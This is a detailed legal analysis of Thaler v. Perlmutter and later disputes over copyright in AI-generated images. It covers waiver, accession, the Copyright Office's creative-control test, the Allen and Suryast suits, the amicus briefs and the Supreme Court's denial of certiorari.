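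Howell had objected to new facts, whereas Millett described her as finding that Thaler had waived an argument. Thaler could have made a better reply by dropping the instructions and relying only on what the Office had known since 2019, that he programmed and used the machine. He could have argued that those facts made him the author as a matter of law, and that the Office should have recognized this itself. He would still have had to explain why he had named the machine as the author.

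### Waiver and forfeiture

Millett used the word "waiver" for what happened at the Copyright Office. Lawyers often use it for any argument a party can no longer raise, but in *United States v. Olano* (1993) the Supreme Court defined it more strictly, as the "intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right". Failing to raise an argument in time is forfeiture.

The difference matters because judges can sometimes excuse a forfeiture, for instance when the error is obvious and ignoring it would be unjust. They are much less willing to help someone who made a deliberate choice and later regretted it.

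Thaler's conduct before the Office looks like waiver in the strict sense, a deliberate choice rather than an oversight. He named a different author, agreed with the examiner that the work lacked traditional human authorship, and repeated this after the Office told him that evidence of human input was missing. He had a lawyer throughout, and he was plainly trying to find out whether a machine's work could have copyright, which he could not have tested by claiming to be the author himself.

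The failure on appeal is closer to forfeiture, because Thaler's lawyers tried to contest Howell's finding but did it badly. Millett wrote that the court "cannot reach" the argument, which is stronger than the rule on forfeiture requires. But the record lacked the facts the judges needed, so they had little reason to make an exception.

### Was "user and programmer" a claim of authorship?

In his reply to the Supreme Court, Abbott argued that the courts had misread Thaler. He wrote that Thaler had denied only "traditional" human authorship and had never said that no human contributed anything. The government attributed the phrase "without any creative contribution from a human actor" to Thaler, but it was the Office's own. Abbott added that the Office had to consider everything in the requests for reconsideration because, according to its own circular, the Review Board considers a claim afresh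 on the applicant's written submission.

He is right about who wrote the phrase, but Thaler's lawyers had not objected to it before. In the motion, Abbott, Lamoureux and Neri listed the Board's acceptance of that description as an undisputed fact. They also explained that the Board had considered only legal questions because "there was no issue of human author involvement".

He is also right that the Board had to read the whole of each request. But in the September 2019 letter, filed by the Department of Justice, the words "user and programmer" appear under the heading "Ownership", just after a list of people who might own the copyright if the machine cannot. They are part of an argument about who should receive a copyright once it exists, and the same letter includes a request that the Office acknowledge the AI as the author.

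Two other passages in the 2019 letter are even harder to reconcile with a claim of authorship. In one, Thaler's lawyer argues that naming AI systems as authors would stop people from receiving "undeserved acknowledgement". In the other, the lawyer warns that the Office's rule will lead people to "inaccurately claim authorship for work done by machines", since anyone in control of an AI system can register its work "simply by listing themselves as an author". Thaler was in control of an AI system, so by his own lawyer's account he would have been making an inaccurate claim if he had listed himself.

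Parts of the letter favor Thaler. It says that recognizing AI authors would also recognize their developers, "who can take credit for the accomplishments of their creations". It also describes the British rule that the author is the person who made the necessary arrangements, which would probably include Thaler. But taking credit for what a machine accomplished is different from accomplishing it oneself, and the letter cites the British rule only to show that other countries protect machine-made works.

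The word "traditional" does not help the argument either. When the Register first wrote about computers in the 1960s, the "traditional elements of authorship" included expression, selection and arrangement. Someone who disclaims those has to explain what other contribution makes him an author. Thaler gave the Office two descriptions of his role, but neither includes anything he did to this picture. Programming the machine is not enough by itself, just as designing a camera does not make someone the author of the photographs people take with it. Using a machine can make someone an author, as it does for photographers, but that depends on what the user does, and the letter lists no prompt, setting, selection or later change.

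The Office could therefore tell from the reference to a user and programmer that a person had been involved, but not that he was claiming to be the author.

### Owning what the machine produces

Thaler also argued that he owned the copyright because he owned the machine. He relied on accession, the rule in property law that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. In the petition, Abbott cited fruit from a tree, calves from a cow, land that a river deposits on its bank and interest on money. He also quoted a sixth-century Irish king who supposedly ruled, "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". Abbott reasoned that if the Creativity Machine had painted on canvas, Thaler would own the canvas, so he should own the copyright too.

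This theory concerns ownership, not authorship. It accepts that the machine was the author and holds that the copyright passed to Thaler "by operation of law", which Section 204(a) allows without a signature. The *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* cites inheritance without a will, a company merger and a dissolving company whose assets went to its shareholders. In each of those cases, however, the law transferred a copyright that a person or company already owned. A machine cannot own a copyright, so Thaler could not receive one from it this way.

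The Department of Justice answered with section 202, which separates owning a copyright from owning a physical object that contains the work. Buying a painting, for example, does not give the buyer the right to sell prints of it. The Department accepted that owning the machine might make Thaler the owner of any physical copies it produced, but this would not give him the copyright in them.

Section 202 is a complete answer to the example of the canvas, but not quite to accession, because the Creativity Machine is not an object that embodies the picture. Thaler claimed that owning the machine that makes pictures gives him the copyright in them. The Department of Justice replied that a new copyright belongs to the author, so the question is whether Thaler was one.

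Accession fits copyright badly. If Ann lends her camera to Ben and he takes a photograph, Ben owns the copyright, though Ann owns the machine that produced it. Abbott could respond that accession applies only when there is no human author, but that would make it a special rule for such works instead of a general principle of property, and Congress has not enacted such a rule. Another difficulty is that a calf exists regardless of property law, whereas a copyright exists only if the statute creates it.

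Thaler's lawyers offered the lower courts a second property theory, which Abbott did not repeat in the petition. Under this theory, the first person to take possession of an unowned thing becomes its owner, so Thaler would own the picture's copyright because he was the first to possess the picture. But a work without copyright is free for everybody to copy, which is different from being a thing that nobody owns yet. If the theory worked, someone who found a forgotten picture with no copyright could acquire a copyright in it just by taking possession. The *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* relies mainly on a 1939 decision that treated possession of a manuscript as evidence of copyright ownership, but that manuscript, *Mein Kampf*, had a human author.

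According to the Department of Justice, both courts had held that Thaler failed to preserve the accession argument. Millett's opinion gives this some support. She described the waived argument as the claim that he was the author because he made and used the machine, but the pages of his brief she cited are mostly about accession and first possession. The waiver finding does not fit accession well, because Thaler had written "Ownership of the machine" on the form and his 2019 letter relied on the right of owners to exploit their property. Whether he waived the argument does not affect the result, because accession cannot give him a copyright that never arose.

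### What a new application could test

No court has decided whether someone who builds, trains and runs an AI system is the author of what it makes. Millett wrote that a work meets the human-authorship requirement if its author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Her statement was dictum, and she did not explain when creating such a system would be enough.

Thaler's case would have been an unusually simple one for considering whether a machine's maker can be the author, because he was the machine's maker, owner and only user. With most AI image generators, a company builds the system and a customer operates it. If building the system made someone the author, the company would have a claim to every customer's pictures. If only the user's choices count, Thaler's programming would not help him, and his claim would depend on what he did as the user.

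Thaler could probably still raise the issue by filing a new application that names himself as the author. Section 408(a) of the Copyright Act lets an owner seek registration at any time while the copyright lasts, and neither that section nor section 410, which covers the examination of claims, bars a new application after a refusal. He could not correct the old application, because section 408(d) provides for correcting a registration and he never received one. A new application would produce a new administrative record, and if the Copyright Office refused it, he could eventually ask a court to review that refusal. His waiver of the argument in the first case would not by itself prevent him from making it to the Office in a new application.

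Thaler's earlier statements would be a greater obstacle. In the Copyright Office's file, he says that the machine created the picture autonomously, and his lawyer confirms this twice. He would have to explain what he had contributed and why he had not mentioned it before, and a deliberate false statement of a material fact in an application is a crime. Courts sometimes hold people to a position that won them an earlier case, but Thaler lost, so that rule would probably not apply. The Office could still find the new account hard to believe.

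### The Indian application

Thaler faced a similar choice in India. Thyagarajan (2026), in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reported that the Indian Copyright Office refused to register an artwork with the same title, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", after Thaler declined to amend the author's name. He had named himself as the owner and an AI system called DABUS as the author, whereas in the United States he had named the Creativity Machine as the author.

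Unlike the American statute, section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act of 1957 defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, held that DABUS could not be that person, because the law recognizes it as neither a human being nor a legal person. He concluded that Thaler had caused the picture to be created. He also accepted that work generated with AI can be original enough for copyright, so Thaler might well have obtained a registration if he had named himself as the author.

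Thaler gave the Indian office details that are missing from the American record. According to Thyagarajan, he said that he had designed and configured DABUS and trained it on selected thesaurus entries, English sentences and photographs he had taken. But he insisted that it produced the final image without a text prompt or any human intervention at the time. Pandit replied that "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", and noted that DABUS had not chosen its own design, training method or inputs.

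If both applications concern the same picture, the Indian account makes the 2023 motion look doubtful. Thaler's lawyers told Judge Howell that he "provided instructions", but he told the Indian office there was no prompt. The two statements are compatible only if the instructions were the program and its training. His refusal to change the author's name also suggests that leaving himself off the American form was deliberate.

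Pandit's finding would not bind an American examiner, and it would be hard to reach under American law. He had to decide only who caused the picture to be created. No section of the US Copyright Act makes that person the author, so Thaler would have to show that taking the training photographs and configuring the system gave him a creative part in the resulting image.

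## Applying the ruling to work that people make with AI

Few applicants have reason to name a machine as the author, as Thaler did. Someone who makes a picture with an AI image generator normally claims to be the picture's author, and whether that claim succeeds depends on how much of the picture the person created. Millett discussed such claims only because Thaler had argued that the human-authorship requirement wrongly leaves works made with AI unprotected.

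### The person who "created, operated, or used" the AI

Millett answered that the human-authorship requirement does not prevent copyright in work made by AI or with its help, as long as the author is a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence".

That statement is dictum. The court had to decide whether an application naming only a machine as the author could succeed, and it would have reached the same result without mentioning people who use AI. The statement might have mattered to Thaler's claim that he was the author, but he had waived that claim.

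When Judge Millett described the author as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", she meant that the author must be human, not that every user is an author. The three verbs can also refer to different people, since one company may build an image generator, another may run it and a customer may type the request. Immediately afterwards she quoted Copyright Office guidance under which registration depends on the circumstances, particularly how the tool works and "how it was used to create the final work". An examiner would not need to ask how the applicant had used the tool if any use were enough.

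Millett did not decide whether the Office was right to refuse claims by people who named themselves as authors, but she cited some of the critics. The Motion Picture Association had warned that a broad definition of generative AI could cover older technology that its members already use to make films. Law professors supporting Thaler had called the Office's guidelines "somewhat paradoxical". The Department of Justice later summarized this part of her opinion for the Supreme Court, writing that copyright in AI-assisted work "remains potentially available". "Potentially" is the Department's word, but it describes her position accurately.

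Her statement does help applicants in one way, because it means that using AI does not by itself disqualify a work. An examiner could not cite the ruling to refuse a novel whose writer had used AI to correct the spelling. Howell had foreseen the harder cases in 2023, when she predicted "challenging questions" about how much human input makes an AI user an author, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Art generated by AI can’t be copyrighted, DC court says*.

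### Would people create less?

Thaler also argued that people will invest less in creative AI if nobody can own what it produces. Millett replied that copyright exists mainly to benefit the public, and that the Supreme Court treats the owner's reward as "a secondary consideration". Thaler therefore had to explain why the public would get fewer original works, and Millett found that he had not. Machines "do not respond to economic incentives", so the Creativity Machine would not produce more pictures if it could hold copyrights. People do respond to incentives, but the human-authorship requirement still lets people like Thaler seek rights in works they make with AI's help.

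Her remark about machines does not answer Thaler, because his lawyer had made the same point to the Copyright Office in 2019. Her remark about people is a better answer, but its strength depends on how easily people can get copyright in what they make with AI, a question she left undecided. If writing a prompt (a typed request to an AI system) is not enough to earn copyright, people who only write prompts do not have the incentive she described.

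It is hard to tell whether the public would lose anything as a result. People probably need little incentive to generate a picture that costs almost nothing, though they may need a great deal to build the system that generates it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports some people's concern that protection would do harm, because a flood of AI-generated material would weaken people's incentive to create.

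Millett accepted that people might one day build creative machines that do respond to incentives. Her example was *Star Trek*'s Data, who she wrote might be a worse poet than ChatGPT but has intelligence comparable to a human being's. She left the question of such machines to "Congress and the Copyright Office". But on her reading, the Act requires a human author, and an agency cannot change that, so the Office could do little except advise Congress.

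### The Office's test of creative control

The ruling does not specify how much a person must contribute, so applicants have to look to the Office's policy. Under its guidance of March 16, 2023, an examiner asks whether a person or a machine produced the work's "traditional elements of authorship", such as its literary or artistic expression. If a machine produced them and the user did not "exercise ultimate creative control", the Office refuses registration. The Department of Justice quoted the guidance's summary of the test: "what matters is the extent to which the human had creative control over the ...".

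The word "expression" matters because copyright does not protect ideas. Anyone may paint a sunset over a harbor, but copying another painter's version requires permission. The Office gives the example of a user asking for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user has chosen a subject and a style, which are ideas, while the system chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compares this user to a customer who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. It accepts that AI can also be a tool, like a camera or a guitar pedal. It also accepts that a person can select or arrange AI-generated material creatively enough to have copyright in the result.

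The U.S. Copyright Office then asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. In its January 2025 report, the Office concluded that existing law was adequate. It found that, with the AI tools then generally available, a user who only writes prompts does not have "sufficient control" over the output, because prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). According to the report, people can still have copyright in their own work that remains perceptible in the output, in a creative selection or arrangement of outputs, and in creative changes to them.

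The finding about prompts depends partly on what the technology can do, so it can go out of date, as CONTU's description of computers as inert did. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a Colorado lawsuit, the Office's lawyers acknowledged that models released in early 2025 "offer some ability to iteratively edit images in plain English", but set them aside because the picture in that case dated from 2022. A user who can tell a newer model to move a lamp to the left, turn a dress green and keep everything else controls more of the details than someone who can only ask for another picture. The lawyers did not say whether that would be enough for copyright. In January 2026 the Office was still relying on the 2023 guidance and the 2025 report.

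### Disclaiming what the machine made

An applicant must also exclude AI-generated material from the claim if it forms more than a trivial part of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office bases this duty on section 409(10), which lets the Register ask for information that bears on the "existence, ownership, or duration of the copyright". A brief description is enough. The applicant does not have to list every tool or work out how much of the work each one produced.

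The Office applied the same practice to other material long before image generators existed. A publisher that adds an introduction and illustrations to a novel whose copyright has expired must disclaim the novel. Without the disclaimer, the publisher could use its registration certificate in court against someone who copied only the old novel, even though anyone may copy it.

The policy does allow many registrations. In January 2025 the Office reported that it had registered "hundreds of works that incorporate AI-generated material". A year later its lawyers told the Colorado court that it had granted "thousands" of registrations for works created using AI. For this they cited only the 2025 report, which gives the lower figure, so the increase is hard to check. The two figures may also cover different things, since a work created with AI's help need not contain anything the AI generated.

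These registrations cover only what people contributed, so neither figure shows that the Office has accepted AI-generated material itself. The registrations are also a small share of the roughly half a million applications the Office examines each year. Nobody knows how many other applicants used AI without mentioning it.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The Office applied the same approach to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shortly before it issued the guidance. Kristina Kashtanova had written the text and used Midjourney, an AI system that turns prompts into images, to generate the pictures. The Office began proceedings to cancel the registration after discovering that Kashtanova had not disclosed the use of Midjourney. Kashtanova described making the pictures by trial and error, with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts".

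In a letter dated February 21, 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova was not the author of the pictures, no matter how many prompts each had taken. It issued a new registration covering the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures with the text. The Office also accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures "could provide human authorship".

On this view, a rival who reprints whole pages of the comic infringes the copyright, but one who prints a single unedited picture on a poster does not. A registration like Kashtanova's is therefore worth much more to someone selling a book than to someone selling the pictures.

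### *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*

Jason Allen applied on September 21, 2022, to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that had won a prize in a state art competition. He named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner knew from national news coverage that Allen had used the AI tool Midjourney, and asked him how he had made the picture.

Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four images. He picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations on it, and selected the version he liked. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

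The examiner told Allen that the finished picture showed "new creative authorship" of his own, and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He declined. The Office refused the application and confirmed the refusal twice, because the Midjourney image remained "in substantial form" in the final work and he would not exclude it.

Allen also refused to reveal his prompts, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick. He said only that they covered things such as the subject, tone, colors, composition and style. This weakened his case, because the Office could not compare his final prompt with the picture to see which details he had asked for. As in Thaler's case, a reviewing court has to work from what the applicant told the Office.

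### The suit in Colorado

Allen sued in the federal district court in Colorado in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reported that he hired Thaler's lawyer in April 2025. Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* dates his motion for judgment to August 25, 2025. Law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him nine days later. The Office answered with its own motion on January 16, 2026. The case was still pending on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

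The U.S. Copyright Office relies on the Supreme Court's statement in *Reid* that an author is generally "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Two appeals court decisions show how this applies when someone else does the physical work. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company's software should do, and the court held that she was not an author of the program. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man gave a printer a set of maps and directed in detail how to combine them. The court held that he could be the author because the printer had carried out his instructions mechanically.

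Allen's claim to the Midjourney image therefore depends largely on whether the system behaved more like the printer or the programmers. The Office's best evidence is that Midjourney can produce quite different images from the same words. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve images of green owl-shaped pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes. Midjourney warned users that anything they leave out "will be randomized", and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. Allen did not claim to have specified how many people should appear in his picture, what they should wear or where the light should fall.

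Allen compares himself to a photographer and argues that chance does not prevent copyright. The Office agrees that an author can claim copyright in an accidental result, but only if the result is the author's own expression and not a machine's. It also argues that the number of prompts is irrelevant because copyright does not reward effort. It adds that the need for hundreds of attempts, if anything, shows how little control Allen had.

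The Office is persuasive about details Allen never mentioned, but it overstates its case in claiming that he could only accept or reject a whole image at each stage. The Office itself says he used the feature for generating variations "similar to the chosen image's overall style and composition", so his choice influenced the images that followed. He was still choosing among pictures the system offered, which is more like an art buyer asking for another version than like painting. A court that gave weight to this influence would have to explain how much of it is enough.

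Millett's ruling helps the Office only in arguing that an author must be human. D.C. Circuit rulings do not bind a Colorado judge, and Allen denies that the Act requires a human author. But his main argument is that the picture has a human author. Even if Judge William Martínez adopted everything Millett held, he would still have to decide whether it does.

Relying only on the disclaimer rule would not avoid the problem, because Allen had to disclaim the Midjourney image only if he was not its author. Even if Allen wins, he might not get a registration immediately. The Office argues that the court could only order it to reconsider the application.

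### Later cases

In May 2026, *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a post on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, predicted that the Colorado decision would probably be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough. No US court had yet applied Millett's ruling to decide a claim by someone who used AI as a tool. Lawyers abroad have also cited the ruling. An order of the Delhi High Court (2026) records that Google's lawyer relied on Millett's list of the attributes of authors.

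A second American challenge began on May 8, 2026, when *Suryast U.S. Enterprises v. Perlmutter* was filed in federal court in California over the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture made with AI. Moreno (2026), in *Copyright Office Sued Over Rejection Of AI 'Starry Night' Art*, reported that the suit followed a yearslong attempt to register it. The artist, Ankit Sahni, started with his own photograph of a sunset. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, he gave an AI system the photograph, Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number that set how strongly to apply Van Gogh's style. The Copyright Office's Review Board refused registration for lack of human authorship. India's copyright office initially registered the same picture with Sahni and the AI system as co-authors.

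IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni may have a stronger argument than Allen, because his own photograph is visible in the result and it is unclear what he should disclaim. The Office's 2025 report supports him on the photograph but less on the style, since choosing to imitate Van Gogh is an idea and the AI system produced the brushwork. He might therefore obtain a registration that protects little beyond his existing copyright in the photograph.

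He argues in his lawsuit that the Office acted arbitrarily by applying a blanket rule without considering his particular choices. If he wins on that ground, the court might only order the Office to reconsider his application. A win could still help other applicants, because the Office promises to judge each work on its facts.

### Four claims compared

Suppose a designer uses an image generator to make pictures of a lighthouse. Whether the designer can register a copyright in them depends on what the designer did and how the application describes it.

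| Claim | Does Millett's ruling decide it? | Does the Office's policy decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer names the image generator as the sole author | Yes, there is no copyright | Yes, the Office refuses |
| The designer claims a picture but only wrote prompts | No | Yes for tools covered by the 2025 finding, and the Office refuses |
| The designer selects twelve pictures and arranges them with captions to tell a story | No | Mostly, since the Office registers a creative selection and arrangement and the captions, but not the pictures |
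| The designer repaints the sky by hand and adds a boat | No | Only in part, since the Office registers the changes if they are creative enough |

The ruling settles only claims that name a machine as the author. The Copyright Office says that someone who only wrote prompts is not the author of the output, but Allen is challenging that position in court. The position could also change as the technology does.

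The designer with twelve pictures has a safer claim because, like the one in *Zarya of the Dawn*, it depends on combining the pictures creatively. In the Office's view, picking the best of the twelve would not be enough, since Allen also picked his favorite.

Neither the ruling nor the policy specifies how much a person must change. The Office's statements about Allen's edits, for example, have varied in certainty. The examiner saw "new creative authorship" in them, but the Review Board wrote that Allen would have to explain in a new application why they were copyrightable. In court, the Office's lawyers said that he "likely could have" registered the work with a disclaimer, and in the next paragraph that the Office "would have" issued a certificate.

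### Mistakes on the form

Anyone making one of these claims must also describe it accurately. Apart from the criminal penalty for deliberate falsehoods, the main danger is that a mistake will be discovered when the owner sues someone for copying.

Under section 411(b), a certificate with inaccurate information still supports an infringement suit unless the applicant knew that the information was inaccurate and the Register would have refused registration if she had known. Someone who only wrote prompts but knowingly claims the whole picture could meet both conditions. The U.S. Copyright Office cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else created.

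In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake of law or fact can excuse an inaccuracy in a registration application. A designer who sincerely believed that prompting made her the author might therefore keep her registration, though that belief has become harder to claim since the Copyright Office published its guidance. An applicant who thinks the Office is wrong can disclose the use of AI and challenge a refusal, without risking an inaccurate certificate.

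Disclaiming too much can also cause problems. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a decision under which the application determines the scope of the registered claim. If the designer disclaimed the whole lighthouse picture, including the boat she painted herself, she might be unable to rely on that registration against someone who copied the boat. She would still own the copyright in the boat, but would probably need another registration before suing over it.

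Owners are safest keeping their prompts, the original outputs and the edited versions, so that they can show which parts a human made. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that some businesses using AI to write code are already documenting their engineers' contributions. They are also relying more on trade secret law, which protects confidential information whether or not a human wrote it.

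## Working out what the Supreme Court's refusal changes

After losing the appeal in March 2025, Thaler could ask the appeals court to reconsider or ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and he did both. On May 2 he asked for a rehearing by the same three judges and for one by the full court ("en banc"), which can overrule a three-judge panel. The court refused both requests on May 12.

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. The losing side files a petition for certiorari, and the Court hears the case if at least four of the nine justices want to. The docket on SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, shows how Thaler's petition progressed:

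| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | Chief Justice John Roberts gave Thaler 60 more days to file |
| October 9, 2025 | Thaler filed his petition |
| October 28, 2025 | The government waived its right to respond |
| November 26, 2025 | The Court asked the government for a response |
| January 23, 2026 | The Department of Justice filed its opposition |
| February 9, 2026 | Thaler filed his reply |
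| February 27, 2026 | The petition was on the list for the justices' private conference |
| March 2, 2026 | The Court denied the petition |

The government often waives its response when it thinks a petition has little chance, and the Court rarely grants a petition without first seeing a response. The Court's November request for a response therefore suggests that at least one justice wanted to know more, but not that anyone was persuaded. The entry for March 2 reads "Petition DENIED" and gives no reasons.

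In 2023 the Court declined to consider an earlier petition from Thaler on whether an AI system can be an inventor under patent law, as the Department of Justice pointed out in its opposition.

### Two versions of the question

Abbott's petition asked the Supreme Court to decide whether copyright can cover works that an AI system outputs "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Department of Justice described the question as whether the appeals court had correctly upheld the refusal to register an image "for which no human author had been identified".

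Abbott's version of the question is much broader because it includes the words "direct" and "traditional". Someone who writes six hundred prompts makes a contribution, but arguably not a direct or traditional one, so a ruling for Thaler on this question might also have helped Jason Allen. The Department's version covers only applications like Thaler's.

Later in the petition, Abbott stated the question differently, as "simply whether the AI owner/user/developer is the owner" of what the AI creates. The Court could have reached that ownership question only after deciding that there was a copyright to own.

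### Was this a suitable case?

Lawyers call a case a good "vehicle" if it would let the Court decide an important question without other issues getting in the way. Abbott called Thaler's case an ideal vehicle because nobody disputed the facts and the administrative record was short. He also argued that if the Court waited for a later case, the Copyright Office would already have done irreversible harm to the development of creative AI.

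The Department replied that no appeals court had ruled the other way. Disagreement among those courts is the most common reason the Supreme Court takes a case. The Department also argued that Thaler "vastly overstates the significance" of the case, because it did not concern people who use AI as a tool.

In his reply, Abbott wrote that there could be no disagreement yet because this was the Office's first published refusal of an AI-generated work and the first court challenge to one. He added that the Office had refused to protect pictures that involved far more human work than Thaler's, citing *Zarya of the Dawn* and *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*.

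Abbott's first point is fair, and waiting for appeals courts to disagree can take years. But the Department had the stronger argument overall. Abbott's second point undermines his claim that the case was ideal. The issue was important because of the millions of people who, unlike Thaler, do not disclaim a traditional contribution. Thaler's disclaimer made the facts simple, but it also meant that a decision in his case would have given those people little guidance. Abbott also assured the justices that there was no procedural obstacle, yet he asked them to consider Thaler's "non-traditional and indirect creative contributions". That was close to the argument the appeals court had refused to hear because Thaler had waived it.

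### The outside briefs

The Court accepted two amicus, or "friend of the court," briefs from people or groups who were not parties to the case. Both briefs formally supported Thaler.

The first brief came from 14 academics, researchers and lawyers, along with a law school clinic. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Prof. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid*, Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues made a mainly economic argument. If anyone may copy AI-generated work, they wrote, free riders will exploit other people's investments, and companies may move to countries that protect such work. They expected small businesses and disabled artists to suffer most. They gave the example of Sean Aaberg, a board game illustrator who used generative AI to keep working after a stroke.

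Aaberg's situation is a good reason to protect people who make art with AI, but it has little to do with Thaler's application. Under Millett's ruling, an artist who directs a tool can still claim to be the author. The brief also accuses the appeals court of deferring to the Copyright Office, although Millett had promised to exercise independent judgment and began with the statute's text.

The second brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and Eagle Forum Education* (Schlafly, 2025), came from two conservative groups that were more worried about human authors than about Thaler. They wanted the Court to decide whether the Constitution allows any copyright for machine-made work. They pointed out that *Feist* had made originality a constitutional requirement, and argued that the Court should likewise settle the constitutional meaning of "Authors". Otherwise, they argued, lobbyists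 could persuade Congress to redefine the word, and human authors could not be sure that their incentives would last. The groups also warned that owners of AI systems might file huge numbers of automatically generated infringement suits, since damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

These are serious concerns, but the case was poorly suited to addressing them. The appeals court had declined to decide the constitutional question, and the Supreme Court usually reviews what lower courts have decided. Schlafly suggested sending the question back to the appeals court if the justices wanted its opinion first, but neither Thaler nor the government had asked for that.

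A third brief, *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae* (Bishop, 2026), supported neither side. Bishop dismissed machine authorship as a distraction, because only legal persons can own property and AI is just software that people operate. Bishop mainly objected to the Office's policy on prompts. Courts had protected the screen displays of video games, which software generates, and *Feist* requires only a little creativity. Bishop argued that even a prompt as simple as "image of a leather tome" meets that standard.

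Bishop also wanted the Office to return to its "rule of doubt", under which it registered a work if a court might reasonably find it eligible, and left hard questions to judges. The Office's 1984 manual included the rule, but by 2014 the Office had largely abandoned it. Reviving it would probably help Allen more than Thaler, because there is real doubt about whether writing prompts can count as authorship, but very little, after Millett's ruling, about whether a machine can be named as the author.

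The Court did not accept Bishop's brief for filing in January. Bishop then prepared a motion for leave to file it late, and the docket shows the brief as submitted again on March 8, six days after the Court denied the petition.

### Thaler's request to wait

Three weeks after telling the Court that the creative and AI industries "cannot wait", Thaler asked it to hold his petition until it had resolved two other cases (Abbott, 2025, *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*). *Blanche v. Perlmutter* concerned the Trump administration's attempt to remove Perlmutter as Register, and *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

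Abbott gave two reasons. Perlmutter was a named party, so her removal might change who the proper respondent was. The administration had also criticized her AI policies, so the rules at issue might soon change.

Neither reason is strong. When an official sued in an official capacity leaves office, the successor normally becomes the party, and Thaler had also sued the Copyright Office. The policy conflicts mentioned in the letter are between the Office's views and recent rulings on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. Those rulings concern the use of copyrighted works to train AI, not who authored what the AI produces. The Department of Justice added that the Review Board had made its final decision in Thaler's case years before either dispute arose. The docket records the letter but no separate answer to it.

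### What the denial means

The denial ended Thaler's case and left the appeals court's judgment in place, but it did not decide whether that judgment was right. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in 1950 that a denial means only that fewer than four justices thought the Court should hear the case. The justices who voted against hearing Thaler's case may have agreed with Millett, thought the record unsuitable, or preferred to wait for other courts to rule.

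The D.C. Circuit adopted the human-authorship requirement, and the Supreme Court declined to review its decision. It is therefore wrong to say that the Supreme Court confirmed the requirement or ruled that AI-generated art cannot have copyright. Earlier denials, such as the Court's 2011 refusal to hear *Kelley*, the garden case, do not give this one more weight, because refusals to hear cases do not create a holding.

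The denial creates no national precedent either. If another case raises the question, the justices can decide it without giving the denial any weight.

### Whom the ruling binds

The appeal court's decision has different effects on different courts:

| Court | Effect of Millett's ruling |
|---|---|
| Later three-judge panels of the D.C. Circuit | Must follow it |
| The full D.C. Circuit | Can overrule it |
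| Federal district court in Washington | Must follow it |
| Other federal appeals and district courts | May follow it if they find it persuasive |
| Supreme Court | Free to reject it |

Only the ruling's holdings are binding, so a district judge in Washington must accept that a work needs a human author, even if it was made for hire. The judge could still decide that writing prompts makes someone an author, because the D.C. Circuit did not rule on that.

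Schlafly wrote that the ruling is enforceable in the District of Columbia while "the 50 states remain under a cloud of unease". That is roughly right about courts, but it understates the practical effect. The Copyright Office applies the human-authorship requirement to applications from the whole country, so it refuses any that name a machine as the author. The Office followed this practice long before Millett's ruling, which removed the most direct threat to it.

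An applicant who wants to challenge the requirement can still look for another court. People suing a federal agency can usually do so where they live, and Allen sued in Colorado. The same challenge would lose in Washington, D.C., where Millett's opinion binds the trial judges. A judge in a state whose federal appeals court has not decided the question would have to consider the arguments afresh.

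A dispute could also arise without a suit against the Office. Under section 411(a) of the Copyright Act, someone whose application has been refused can still sue a person who copied the work, after notifying the Register, who may join the case to argue about whether the work can be registered. If the owner of an image-generating machine brought such a suit in Texas, the judge would have to decide whether the picture had a copyright, and neither the Office's refusal nor Millett's ruling would settle the question. Such a case could start a conflict between appeals courts, although the arguments from the statute's text would be the same everywhere and are hard to overcome.

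### Protection in Britain

In his reply to the Supreme Court, Abbott argued that Britain and China already protect AI-generated works and that this puts Americans at a competitive disadvantage. His petition had not mentioned either country. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues had discussed both in their brief, but the Department of Justice did not respond to the comparison in its opposition.

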